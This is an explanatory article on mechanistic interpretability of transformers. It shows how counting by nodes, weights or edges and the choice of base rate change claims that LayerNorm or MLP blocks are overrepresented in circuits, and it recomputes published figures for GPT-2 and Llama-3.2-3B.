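# Correcting for component size and base rates in claims about what neural network circuits are made of

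## Circuits, component types and what overrepresentation means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks' internal computations produce their behaviour. Much of this work involves finding circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's weights, nodes or edges that a discovery method identifies as responsible for a behaviour, such as adding two numbers or completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers often describe what a circuit is made of, and some report that one type of component makes up more of it than they expected. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, reported this of LayerNorm in GPT-2. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reported it of MLP blocks in several newer models. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, found a concentration in value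 projections when they searched for the best weights to train in a small fine-tuning adapter.

Claims that a circuit contains more of some component type than expected often don't state the baseline for comparison. Whether a type is overrepresented depends on what one counts, how large the components are, and which components the discovery method tends to pick regardless of the task.

### The parts of a transformer

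A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of *d* numbers. Each layer in a stack adds to these vectors, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard layer as two additions. The attention block computes an update from the stream and adds it, then the MLP block does the same with the result. Because the updates only accumulate, the output of any component remains available to every later one, so a component in layer 1 can feed one in layer 10 directly.

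The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It contains several parallel attention heads, each with four weight matrices, or projections. The query and key projections turn the vector at each position into a query and a key. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and each earlier one, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The value projection turns the vector at each position into a value, which contains the information the head takes from that position. The head sums the values using the weights, and the output projection maps the sum back to *d* numbers for the residual stream.

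The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. One matrix expands the position's vector to a larger number of values, a nonlinear function acts on each value, and a second matrix maps the result back to *d* numbers. The values in the middle are the block's neurons. Barez and colleagues associate these blocks with transforming features and retrieving facts.

LayerNorm is a rescaling step that modern models place before each block. It subtracts the mean of a vector, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). For simplicity, an analyst can fold the scale and shift into the next matrix. Folding leaves no separate LayerNorm weights to select, so the analyst partly decides whether LayerNorm counts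 as a component type.

These parts differ greatly in size. In a layer with *d* = 1,000, ten heads of width 100 and an MLP block with 4,000 neurons, the attention block has 4 million weights and the MLP block has 8 million, excluding biases. A LayerNorm has 2,000 parameters. Sizes also vary within a type. Llama 3 uses grouped query attention, in which several query heads share one key and one value projection, so the layer's key and value projections are each smaller than its query projection.

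### What a circuit is

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as the part of a network's computational graph that produces a given behaviour, where the nodes are components and the edges are the flow of information between them. Their worked example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, for example by predicting C after A B C A B. An early attention head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding C also carries information about B. At the second B, a later head attends to the position carrying that information and retrieves C. In a two-layer model containing only attention, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour.

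Researchers check a circuit by intervening on the network. If they disable the circuit and the behaviour degrades, the circuit is necessary. If they disable everything outside it and the behaviour survives, it is sufficient. A common score for the latter is faithfulness, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define as

faithfulness = (score of circuit − score of empty circuit) / (score of full network − score of empty circuit).

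The score here measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means it matches the full network. Circuits usually fall short of 1, and Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

### Two families of discovery method

One family of methods ranks units by an attribution score, an estimate of how much each unit affects the output. The basic procedure, activation patching, runs the model on a normal input and an altered one, replaces one unit's activation in the normal run with its value from the altered run, and measures the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every unit. Edge attribution patching instead approximates the scores for all edges at once by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output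 measure. A refinement averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. The researcher then chooses a cut-off. Li and Subramani keep the top *K*% of nodes and try values of *K* from 1 to 30. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the general practice is to take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%.

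The other family trains a mask. Every unit receives a gate with a value between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts the gates while the network's weights stay fixed. In Ge and colleagues' version, the training objective combines a faithfulness loss, which penalises departures from the original model's predictions, with a sparseness loss, which penalises the average openness of the gates. Training stops when the mask reaches a chosen sparsity, and the units with open gates form the circuit. A mask can account for combinations of units, because the value of one gate depends on which others are open. Mueller and colleagues point out that attribution methods instead estimate the effect of removing each edge on its own. Barez and colleagues report that mask methods usually find sparser circuits than the alternatives, but that randomness and settings such as the learning rate affect the result.

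### The unit of selection

Both families need a list of candidates, which the researcher chooses. The unit of selection is whatever the method keeps or drops one at a time. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) says that what counts as a network component is still under debate, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) treats weight circuits and edge circuits as separate objects that one algorithm can search for together.

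Ge and colleagues select single weights. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, select edges. On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, their algorithm kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. Li and Subramani ran the same attribution methods twice, once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and once with individual MLP neurons as nodes and attention heads excluded. Their models had between 234 and 1,188 candidate nodes in the first case and between 229,376 and 350,208 in the second. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains masks over blocks, heads and neurons in one optimisation, so a single search selects from units of very different sizes.

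The choice changes how much of the network a component type seems to occupy. If each head in the invented layer above is a node, the MLP block is one node among 11. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) splits every head into query, key, value and output nodes but leaves the MLP layer whole, which would make the block one node among 41. The same block holds two thirds of the layer's weights.

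### Four ratios

Suppose a method chooses among *N* units and keeps *n* of them. A component type supplies *T* of the candidates, and *t* of those end up in the circuit. Four quantities describe the result:

- Base rate = *T* / *N*, the type's fraction of all units that the method could have selected.
- Share = *t* / *n*, the type's fraction of the circuit.
- Retention rate = *t* / *T*, the fraction of the type's own units that the method kept.
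- Enrichment ratio = share / base rate = (*t* / *n*) / (*T* / *N*).

Rearranging the last expression gives (*t* / *T*) / (*n* / *N*), so the enrichment ratio also equals the type's retention rate divided by the overall retention rate. A type is overrepresented when the ratio exceeds 1.

Here is an invented network of 100,000 weights from which a method keeps 10,000.

| Component type | Weights in network | Weights in circuit | Base rate | Share | Retention rate | Enrichment ratio |
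|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 2,000 | 800 | 2% | 8% | 40% | 4.0 |
| Attention | 38,000 | 3,800 | 38% | 38% | 10% | 1.0 |
| MLP | 60,000 | 5,400 | 60% | 54% | 9% | 0.9 |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1.0 |

LayerNorm has the highest retention rate but the smallest share of the circuit. MLP weights make up most of this circuit, even though LayerNorm is overrepresented fourfold. Someone looking only at the retention column might easily write, incorrectly, that LayerNorm makes up a larger share than attention or MLP weights.

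The enrichment ratio cannot exceed *N* / *n* or *N* / *T*, whichever is smaller, because *t* cannot exceed either *n* or *T*. In this circuit, the ratio for LayerNorm could be at most 10. If the method had kept half the network, the ratio for any type could have been at most 2, even if the method had kept all of that type. Ratios from circuits of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

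The ratio also depends on the pool of candidates. Suppose the network has another 100,000 weights in its embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors, and the method keeps none of them. Adding them to the pool halves the base rates in the first three rows but leaves the shares and retention rates there unchanged. The enrichment ratios become 8.0 for LayerNorm, 2.0 for attention and 1.8 for MLP, so all three types are now overrepresented even though the circuit is the same. The pool should include embedding weights only if the method could have selected them.

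### The same problem in gene lists

Biologists have long used this calculation to interpret lists of genes. An experiment identifies genes whose activity differs between, for example, treated and untreated cells, and the biologist tests whether a category of genes has more members on that list than a random draw from a background list would give. The gene categories correspond to component types, and the background list corresponds to the candidate pool. In *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis*, de Oliveira, dos Santos and Feltes (2026) warn that tools often default to the whole genome as background, even when the experiment could detect only some of it, and that this raises the risk of false positives. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, screened 186 articles and found that 95% of analyses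 using overrepresentation tests either lacked an appropriate background list or did not describe one.

The standard test can mislead even with a correct background, because it assumes that every gene has the same chance of selection when the category makes no difference. Young, Wakefield and colleagues (2010) showed in *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq* that RNA-seq, a widely used sequencing technique, violates this assumption because longer genes yield more data and so more statistical power. A category full of long genes therefore tends to look enriched regardless of its biology.

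### What to ask of an overrepresentation claim

Even once the pool is settled, size alone might produce the result, as in the gene-length problem. An MLP block combines the output of thousands of neurons, so replacing its activation may disturb the network more than replacing that of a single head. If scores grow with size, blocks will rank highly on many unrelated tasks. That would be a size bias, meaning that a unit's chance of selection depends on its size or scale, whatever its function. Small component types can also be affected. LayerNorm has few weights, but each of its scale weights multiplies one coordinate of the vector that a whole block receives, while a single MLP weight connects one coordinate to one neuron.

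The method might also have produced the same composition if there were nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights, where uncorrected correlations with the sentiment of film reviews were still nominally significant. A claim about a circuit needs a null model, which is an explicit description of what the method would select if the claim were false. If a mask trained on a network with random weights also keeps 40% of LayerNorm, the fourfold enrichment in the table probably results from the mask's penalty and starting values.

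The enrichment ratio doesn't measure how easily a result could arise by chance. Suppose a graph has 100 nodes, five of them of one type, and a method keeps ten. If two of the five are among the ten, the enrichment ratio is 4, the same as for LayerNorm in the table, but a random draw of ten nodes would include at least two of the five about 8% of the time. If a method keeps 800 of 2,000 weights where a random draw would keep about 200, the corresponding probability is negligible, but only if the weights enter the circuit independently. Weights in the same component share inputs and gradients, and a method may keep or drop many of them together, so 2,000 weights can provide far less evidence than 2,000 independent ones would.

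A real excess that remains after these corrections does not necessarily show what the components do. Most computations in a transformer pass through LayerNorm, and damaging it would probably harm almost any task. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend measuring an intervention's effect on control behaviours as well as on the target. Li and Subramani compare removing a circuit with removing a matched control, which is a random set of components from outside the circuit with the same number of each type as the circuit. If removing the circuit does more harm, its particular components matter to the task. The comparison cannot show that their type matters, because both sets contain the same mix of types.

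## The LayerNorm claim in GPT-2, recomputed

Ge and colleagues' claim about LayerNorm was a side result of a study of how hard it is to change what a circuit has learned. They trained masks over GPT-2's individual weights for tasks involving grammar, hierarchical knowledge and traits such as risk aversion, and obtained circuits that held between 5% and 50% of the weights. They then tried to teach the model new answers by fine-tuning either the circuit or its complement, meaning all the weights outside it. With 5% circuits, the median probability of the new answer was about 0.01% after fine-tuning the circuit and 91% after fine-tuning the complement. The complement of a 5% circuit has 19 times as many weights, so size alone might explain that gap. But the gap remained at 50%, where the two parts are equally large, with probabilities of 0.04% and 99%.

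Ge and colleagues also looked at which component types the circuits contained. They gave figures for two tasks, dna1 (agreement between a determiner and its noun) and h (hierarchical knowledge):

| Component type | dna1, 5% circuit | h, 5% circuit | dna1, 50% circuit | h, 50% circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| MLP | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| LayerNorm | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

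They read these figures as shares of the circuit, with LayerNorm making up a large part and attention and MLPs making up smaller, roughly equal parts. They concluded that LayerNorm plays a "critical role" in the circuits for both tasks.

### Why the figures must be retention rates

The masking method comes from *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024). It covers all the weights of GPT-2 small except the input embedding and the output unembedding, so it can select only attention, MLP and LayerNorm weights. If the columns gave each type's share of a circuit, they would sum to 1. Instead, the 50% columns sum to 1.23 and 1.59, and the 5% columns sum to only 0.46.

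The parameter counts lead to the same conclusion. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. A LayerNorm has one scale and one shift for each number, or 1,536 parameters. The model has two LayerNorms in every layer and one after the last, so its 25 LayerNorms have 38,400 parameters. Khan (2024), in *Counting Number of Parameters in GPT2*, counted 2,362,368 parameters in each attention block of the published model and 4,722,432 in each MLP block, or 28,348,416 and 56,669,184 over 12 layers. Together with the LayerNorm parameters and 39,383,808 embedding parameters, these add up to 124,439,808, which matches the total in *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator.

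Without the embeddings, the mask applied to 85,056,000 weights, so a 5% circuit contains about 4.25 million. Even if the mask had kept every LayerNorm parameter in the network, LayerNorm would have made up only 0.9% of that circuit. A share of 37% would require 1.6 million LayerNorm parameters, about 41 times as many as exist. The mismatch would be worse in a larger GPT-2, because the number of LayerNorm parameters grows in proportion to the vector length *d* while the weight matrices grow with *d*², which makes LayerNorm's base rate roughly 1/(3*d*).

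If the figures are retention rates, they are consistent with the circuit's size. Keeping 4% of attention weights, 5% of MLP weights and 37% of LayerNorm parameters gives 3.98 million weights, or 4.7% of the candidates. Because the table rounds to two decimals, the total could be anywhere between 4.2% and 5.2%. The h column at 50% implies a circuit with 49% of the candidates.

### What the 5% circuit contains

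Multiplying each retention rate by the size of its component type gives the composition of the 5% circuit, which is the same for both tasks:

| Component type | Candidates | Base rate | Retention rate | Weights in circuit | Share | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 38,400 | 0.045% | 37% | 14,200 | 0.4% | 7.9 |
| Attention | 28.3 million | 33.3% | 4% | 1.13 million | 28% | 0.9 |
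| MLP | 56.7 million | 66.6% | 5% | 2.83 million | 71% | 1.1 |
| All | 85.1 million | 100% | 4.7% | 3.98 million | 100% | 1.0 |

LayerNorm has the smallest share by far, and the MLPs have the largest. Attention and MLP weights appear in nearly the proportions that a random draw would give.

LayerNorm is nevertheless overrepresented. The mask kept about 14,200 of its parameters, compared with the 1,800 expected from the overall retention rate. Allowing for rounding, the enrichment ratio is between about 7 and 9, and the maximum is about 21. So Ge and colleagues did find something unusual about LayerNorm, though not what they described. Part of the excess may come from the mask's penalty and starting values, or from the number of other weights that each LayerNorm parameter affects. LayerNorm's retention rate was 37% on two quite different tasks, which suggests that it doesn't depend mainly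 on the task.

The excess is also too small to explain much of the overlap between circuits. Ge and colleagues found that 5% circuits for different tasks shared 13% to 18% of their weights, compared with the 5% expected by chance. LayerNorm could account for at most 0.4 percentage points of that overlap, so the rest must come from attention and MLP weights.

Yu and colleagues' comparison of MLPs with attention needs the same correction. In circuits for factual questions, they counted substantially more open weights in MLPs than in attention, and they connect this with the theory that MLPs store facts. GPT-2 has twice as many MLP weights as attention weights, so a mask that ignored component type would also keep twice as many MLP weights. The base rate can't explain why they found the largest difference in the lower layers, because the two-to-one ratio is the same in every layer.

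### The column that does not add up

The dna1 column at 50% cannot describe a 50% circuit. If a mask keeps 30% of attention weights and 30% of MLP weights, the circuit holds 30% of the candidate weights, because LayerNorm has too few weights to change the total much. That is about 17 million fewer weights than a 50% circuit would hold.

Yu and colleagues' method leaves the embeddings out of the mask, so the missing weights should not come from there. If the mask had covered the embeddings, a 50% circuit would contain 62.2 million weights, and the mask would have kept 93% of the embedding parameters for dna1 but 52% for h. It is hard to see why two tasks would differ so much.

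Another possible explanation, that the training run went past its target and stopped at 30%, is unlikely given Ge and colleagues' overlap figures. They report that the 50% circuits for dna1 and h overlap by 0.61 in both directions. If they measured this as they did for the 5% circuits, as a fraction of one circuit's weights, equal figures imply circuits of about equal size. If h held 49% of the network and dna1 only 30%, an overlap of 61% of h would take up practically all of dna1, and the figure in the other direction would be close to 1.

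The remaining explanations are that the attention and MLP entries were copied incorrectly or came from a different run. The LayerNorm entry of 0.63 is close to the 0.62 for h, so it may well be correct. LayerNorm's enrichment ratio at 50% would then be about 1.3 for both tasks, where the highest possible ratio is about 2.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

A retention rate cannot show that LayerNorm is critical. A more direct test is to remove LayerNorm and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The division by the standard deviation is the hard part to remove because the divisor differs from token to token, so an analyst cannot fold it into the next matrix along with the scale and shift.

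Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the divisor in GPT-2 small's LayerNorms with a fixed average. Doing this in every LayerNorm at once broke the model irreparably, but doing it one LayerNorm at a time, with some fine-tuning after each step, worked. The whole procedure used about 500 million tokens of text. Heimersheim measured performance by cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the best model without LayerNorm reached a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a control with the same fine-tuning but intact LayerNorms. On The Pile, a broader collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850 respectively. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 corresponds to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters,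 which is a real but modest decline in performance for removing a supposedly critical component.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2. Their losses on OpenWebText were:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without LayerNorm | Gap to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
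| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The fair comparison is with the control, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowers the loss on OpenWebText with or without LayerNorm. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a different procedure, which fades out every LayerNorm except the last and reaches losses in the same range at all four sizes.

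The models without LayerNorm performed worse than the control, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The XL model's median loss on The Pile barely changed, but its average loss rose from 2.44 to 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. All the models without LayerNorm were overconfident to some degree. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues traced part of this overconfidence to three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP block. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages harmed the original model but had no effect on the one without LayerNorm. LayerNorm therefore seems to help regulate GPT-2's confidence in its predictions.

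Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". A later version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in the models studied. The narrower wording fits the evidence better, because results from GPT-2, a 2019 model family, don't settle the question for current models.

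These experiments also remove the division and keep the learned scales and shifts, whereas the mask selects among the scales and shifts and keeps the division. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019) come closer to testing the parameters in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*. They found that LayerNorm without scales or shifts outperformed the standard version on four datasets, and they argue that these parameters increase the risk of overfitting. A network that never had the parameters can therefore do well, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 makes no use of the ones it has.

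### Training only the normalisation parameters

Some fine-tuning results make LayerNorm look powerful. In *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2023) adapted five language models with 7 or 13 billion parameters to take images as input. In one variant, they first trained a connector between the image encoder and the language model, then froze everything except LayerNorm, which left 0.003% to 0.004% of the parameters to train. On Flickr30k, an image-captioning benchmark, this variant beat full fine-tuning in three of the five models. With Vicuna-7B, it scored 46.2 against 34.6. In other cases it did much worse. On the perception part of MME, a broad test of image understanding, Llama 2 Chat 7B scored 372 with LayerNorm tuning and 805 with full fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues chose the learning rate for every method by its results on Flickr30k, so the scores on that benchmark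 are probably somewhat inflated.

*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) cites further successes with LayerNorm tuning but notes that researchers have hardly studied why it works.

*Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020) compares BatchNorm parameters with an equal number of other weights. BatchNorm is a relative of LayerNorm that normalises each feature across a batch of examples, and in image networks it has one scale and one shift per channel. The experiment trained either these two parameters or two randomly chosen weights per channel, and left all other weights at their random starting values. Training the BatchNorm parameters gave far higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, matching BatchNorm took 8 randomly chosen weights per channel in the shallower networks and 16 in the deeper ones,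 which is four to eight times as many trained parameters.

This advantage has limits. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) shows how to reproduce a target network exactly by setting only normalisation parameters, but the construction needs *d*² of them per layer, as many as a *d*-by-*d* weight matrix has entries. The result may not apply to networks trained by gradient descent, and extending it to transformers is an open problem.

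These results concern what normalisation parameters can do when someone trains them for a new purpose. They make a high retention rate less surprising, but they are not evidence about what those parameters do in the original GPT-2.

### High leverage and dispensability

LayerNorm parameters have large effects, yet a model can do without them. These findings are compatible because leverage is the effect of changing a parameter while every other weight stays the same, whereas a component is dispensable if the rest of the network can make up for its absence, which usually means changing other weights.

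The algebra of a single neuron shows how both can be true. Let *x̂ᵢ* be the normalised input at coordinate *i*, *γᵢ* and *βᵢ* the LayerNorm scale and shift, *Wⱼᵢ* the weight from that coordinate to neuron *j*, and *bⱼ* the neuron's bias. The neuron receives

Σᵢ *Wⱼᵢ*(*γᵢx̂ᵢ* + *βᵢ*) + *bⱼ*.

In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has 3,072 neurons, so each scale multiplies 3,072 weights. If a mask sets *γᵢ* to zero, none of those weights can pass on information from coordinate *i*. But an analyst can replace every *Wⱼᵢ* with *Wⱼᵢγᵢ*, add Σᵢ *Wⱼᵢβᵢ* to *bⱼ*, and set all the scales to 1 and all the shifts to 0. The neuron receives the same input as before, and the LayerNorm parameters no longer contain anything the model learned.

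The mask in Ge and colleagues' study cannot rewrite *W* to compensate for a removed scale, so it tends to keep a scale whenever the task needs some of the weights it feeds into. This reasoning does not apply to shifts, which only add constants. Shifts make up half of the LayerNorm parameters, and the published figure combines them with the scales. If the mask had dropped every shift, a 37% retention rate would mean that it kept 74% of the scales.

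In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found parameters that had a large effect on a model's performance but were largely dispensable if the model was fine-tuned without them. In BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, they identified two of the 768 coordinates where the LayerNorm scales and shifts were unusually large. Zeroing these in all 12 layers changed only 48 parameters but raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 random LayerNorm parameters raised it to 2.31 on average. They then fine-tuned BERT on nine language-understanding tests. Zeroing the 48 parameters after fine-tuning lowered the scores by 9 to 44 points. Zeroing them before fine-tuning, so that the other weights could adapt, lowered the scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

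The effect is probably not the same size in GPT-2 as in BERT. BERT applies LayerNorm at the end of each layer, so zeroing a coordinate there removes it from everything the next layer receives. GPT-2 normalises a copy of the residual stream before each block, so zeroing a scale there hides the coordinate only from that block. Kovaleva and colleagues found a sensitive coordinate in a larger GPT-2 model, but it was in the output weights of the MLP blocks, and disabling it raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2.

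## Counting by nodes, weights or edges

Researchers who select single weights, as Ge and colleagues did, can simply count them. Most circuit studies select larger units, such as whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Researchers can then describe the circuit's contents by counting the units, the weights inside them or the connections between them, and each count gives a different enrichment ratio.

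### Li and Subramani's circuits

Li and Subramani searched for circuits for six tasks in Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B. Addition (of two-digit numbers) and Boolean Logic require calculation. Indirect object identification (IOI) and CopyColors require the model to find something in the prompt, such as which of two people received a gift or what colour a box is. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are sets of school science questions.

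Each task had 1,000 prompts, each paired with an altered prompt that has a different answer. Two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, were used to score every unit. EAP-IG is edge attribution patching with averaged gradients. RelP needs only one backward pass, which treats quantities such as attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. The top *K*% of units for each prompt formed that prompt's circuit. A task's consensus circuit consisted of every unit that appeared in at least *P*% of its 1,000 circuits. The main results use *K* = 10 and *P* = 50.

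Li and Subramani measured three properties of these circuits:

- Reuse is the average fraction of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit.
- Necessity compares removing the consensus circuit with removing a matched control. It equals (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.
- The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy on a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

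The table gives median reuse and average values for the other two measures, for each choice of unit:

| Units | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

With heads and blocks as units, the same components recurred from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. With neurons as units, few neurons recurred, but the damage was much more specific to the task. Not every task followed this pattern. Boolean Logic circuits had low necessity with either unit, and removing the IOI neuron circuit did not change accuracy on IOI.

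The attribution method also strongly affected which components were in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. With heads and blocks as units, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

### Recounting the MLP blocks by weight

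Li and Subramani report that MLP blocks are substantially overrepresented in circuits relative to their base rate. Their example is Llama-3.2-3B, where MLP blocks are about 4% of the nodes but up to 41% of a circuit. Their appendix tables give higher figures for Addition with the same model and settings, where MLP blocks make up 49% of the EAP-IG consensus circuit and 53% of the RelP one.

The 4% is correct as a count of nodes. The model has 28 layers, each with 24 heads and one MLP block, which makes 672 heads and 28 blocks. But each MLP block has three matrices of 3,072 × 8,192 entries, or 75.5 million weights in total, while all 24 heads in a layer have 25.2 million. MLPs therefore hold 75% of the weights, excluding the embeddings and the few normalisation parameters.

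In this model, grouped query attention makes three heads share each key projection and each value projection, so counting the weights in a head requires deciding how to divide the shared ones. If each head is assigned a third of the weights in the projections it shares, every head has 1.05 million weights and an MLP block has exactly 72 times as many.

The next table applies these sizes to the average EAP-IG circuit for a single prompt, which contains 70 of the 700 nodes:

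| Task | MLP blocks | Heads | Node enrichment of MLPs | Weight enrichment of MLPs | Fraction of all weights in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28.0 | 42.0 | 10.0 | 1.31 | 77% |
| IOI | 21.8 | 48.2 | 7.8 | 1.29 | 60% |
| CopyColors | 20.4 | 49.6 | 7.3 | 1.29 | 56% |
| ARC Easy | 19.1 | 50.9 | 6.8 | 1.29 | 53% |
| Boolean Logic | 17.4 | 52.6 | 6.2 | 1.28 | 49% |
| ARC Challenge | 17.1 | 52.9 | 6.1 | 1.28 | 48% |

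In the Addition circuit, MLP blocks are overrepresented tenfold when one counts nodes, but only by about 30% when one counts weights. The circuit contains 10% of the model's nodes and about three quarters of its weights. Addition is the extreme case, but even the smallest circuit in the table holds nearly half of the model's weights.

How shared projections are counted makes little difference. Assigning each selected head the whole of the key and value projections it uses would lower the weight enrichment for Addition from 1.31 to 1.29 at most. Leaving those projections out of both the circuit and the pool would lower it to 1.23.

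Counting weights also affects how the specificity results should be interpreted. The consensus circuits for Llama-3.2-3B under EAP-IG hold between 44% and 76% of the weights. The corresponding neuron circuits contain between 0.1% and 3% of the neurons, or at most about 2% of the weights. Li and Subramani note this difference in size, which probably explains part of the gap in specificity, because removing half of a model's weights is likely to damage performance on any task, not only the one the circuit came from.

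The six consensus circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. If each circuit kept its number of MLP blocks but the blocks were chosen at random, about three would appear in all six circuits. The number of MLP blocks in each circuit therefore explains only part of the overlap, and the method does repeatedly select the same blocks across tasks.

The circuits also contained too many MLP blocks for the controls to match them exactly in component type. Under EAP-IG, the consensus circuit contained more than half of the MLP blocks for every model and task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits contained at least 16 of the 28, which left at most 12 when a matched control would need at least 16. The controls must therefore have contained fewer MLP blocks than the circuits, and the average necessity of 0.56 may partly reflect this shortage.

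### When every MLP block is already in the circuit

Once a circuit contains all the blocks, their enrichment ratio is simply *N* / *n*, the inverse of the researcher's cut-off, and no longer measures anything about them. The Addition circuits in Llama-3.2-3B illustrate this:

| Cut-off *K* | Nodes in circuit | MLP blocks | Node enrichment of MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 5.9 | 21 |
| 10% | 70 | 28 | 10 |
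| 20% | 140 | 28 | 5 |
| 30% | 210 | 28 | 3.3 |

From 10% onwards, the method keeps every MLP block and adds only heads, so the falling ratio is not evidence that MLPs matter less in larger circuits.

The same ceiling distorts comparisons between models. Li and Subramani report the strongest MLP overrepresentation in the two Gemma models, where MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG consensus circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a single prompt's circuit at the 10% cut-off has 24 nodes, so MLP blocks can fill it completely. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 MLP blocks, and its circuit at the same cut-off has 70 nodes, so MLP blocks can make up at most 40% of it. (A consensus circuit can exceed this limit because it usually has fewer than 70 nodes.) For Addition, MLP blocks make up on average 99% of Gemma's circuits and 40% of Llama's, even though Llama's circuits contain all of the model's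 MLP blocks and Gemma's contain only 91%.

The maximum enrichment ratio is even lower when we count weights. MLPs have a base rate of 75%, so their ratio cannot exceed 1.33. All six tasks come within 5% of that maximum, although the fraction of blocks selected ranges from 61% to 100%. The weight ratio is therefore nearly useless for comparing these tasks.

Retention rates avoid much of this problem. The method keeps or drops whole MLP blocks, and all MLP blocks are the same size, so their retention rate is the same by nodes and by weights. The same is true of heads when each has an equal part of the shared projections. In the Addition circuit, the method kept 100% of MLP blocks and 6.3% of heads, a ratio of 16. For ARC Challenge, it kept 61% and 7.9%, a ratio of about 8. Both ratios still depend on the cut-off.

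### Edges accumulate with depth

Counting edges raises a similar problem for claims about layers. Yu and colleagues' DiscoGP method trains masks over a model's weights and edges together. In GPT-2 small, they found that the attention weights in their circuits were mainly in the lower layers and the edges mainly in the upper layers. For factual questions, they link this to a two-stage account in which early MLPs retrieve a fact and later attention heads pass it on.

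An upper layer has far more edges to choose from, because it can read from every layer below. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* contains a formula for the candidates. In a model with *H* heads per layer, the number of edges that enter layer *i*, counting from zero, is

3*H*[(*H* + 1)*i* + 1] + [(*H* + 1)*i* + 1 + *H*].

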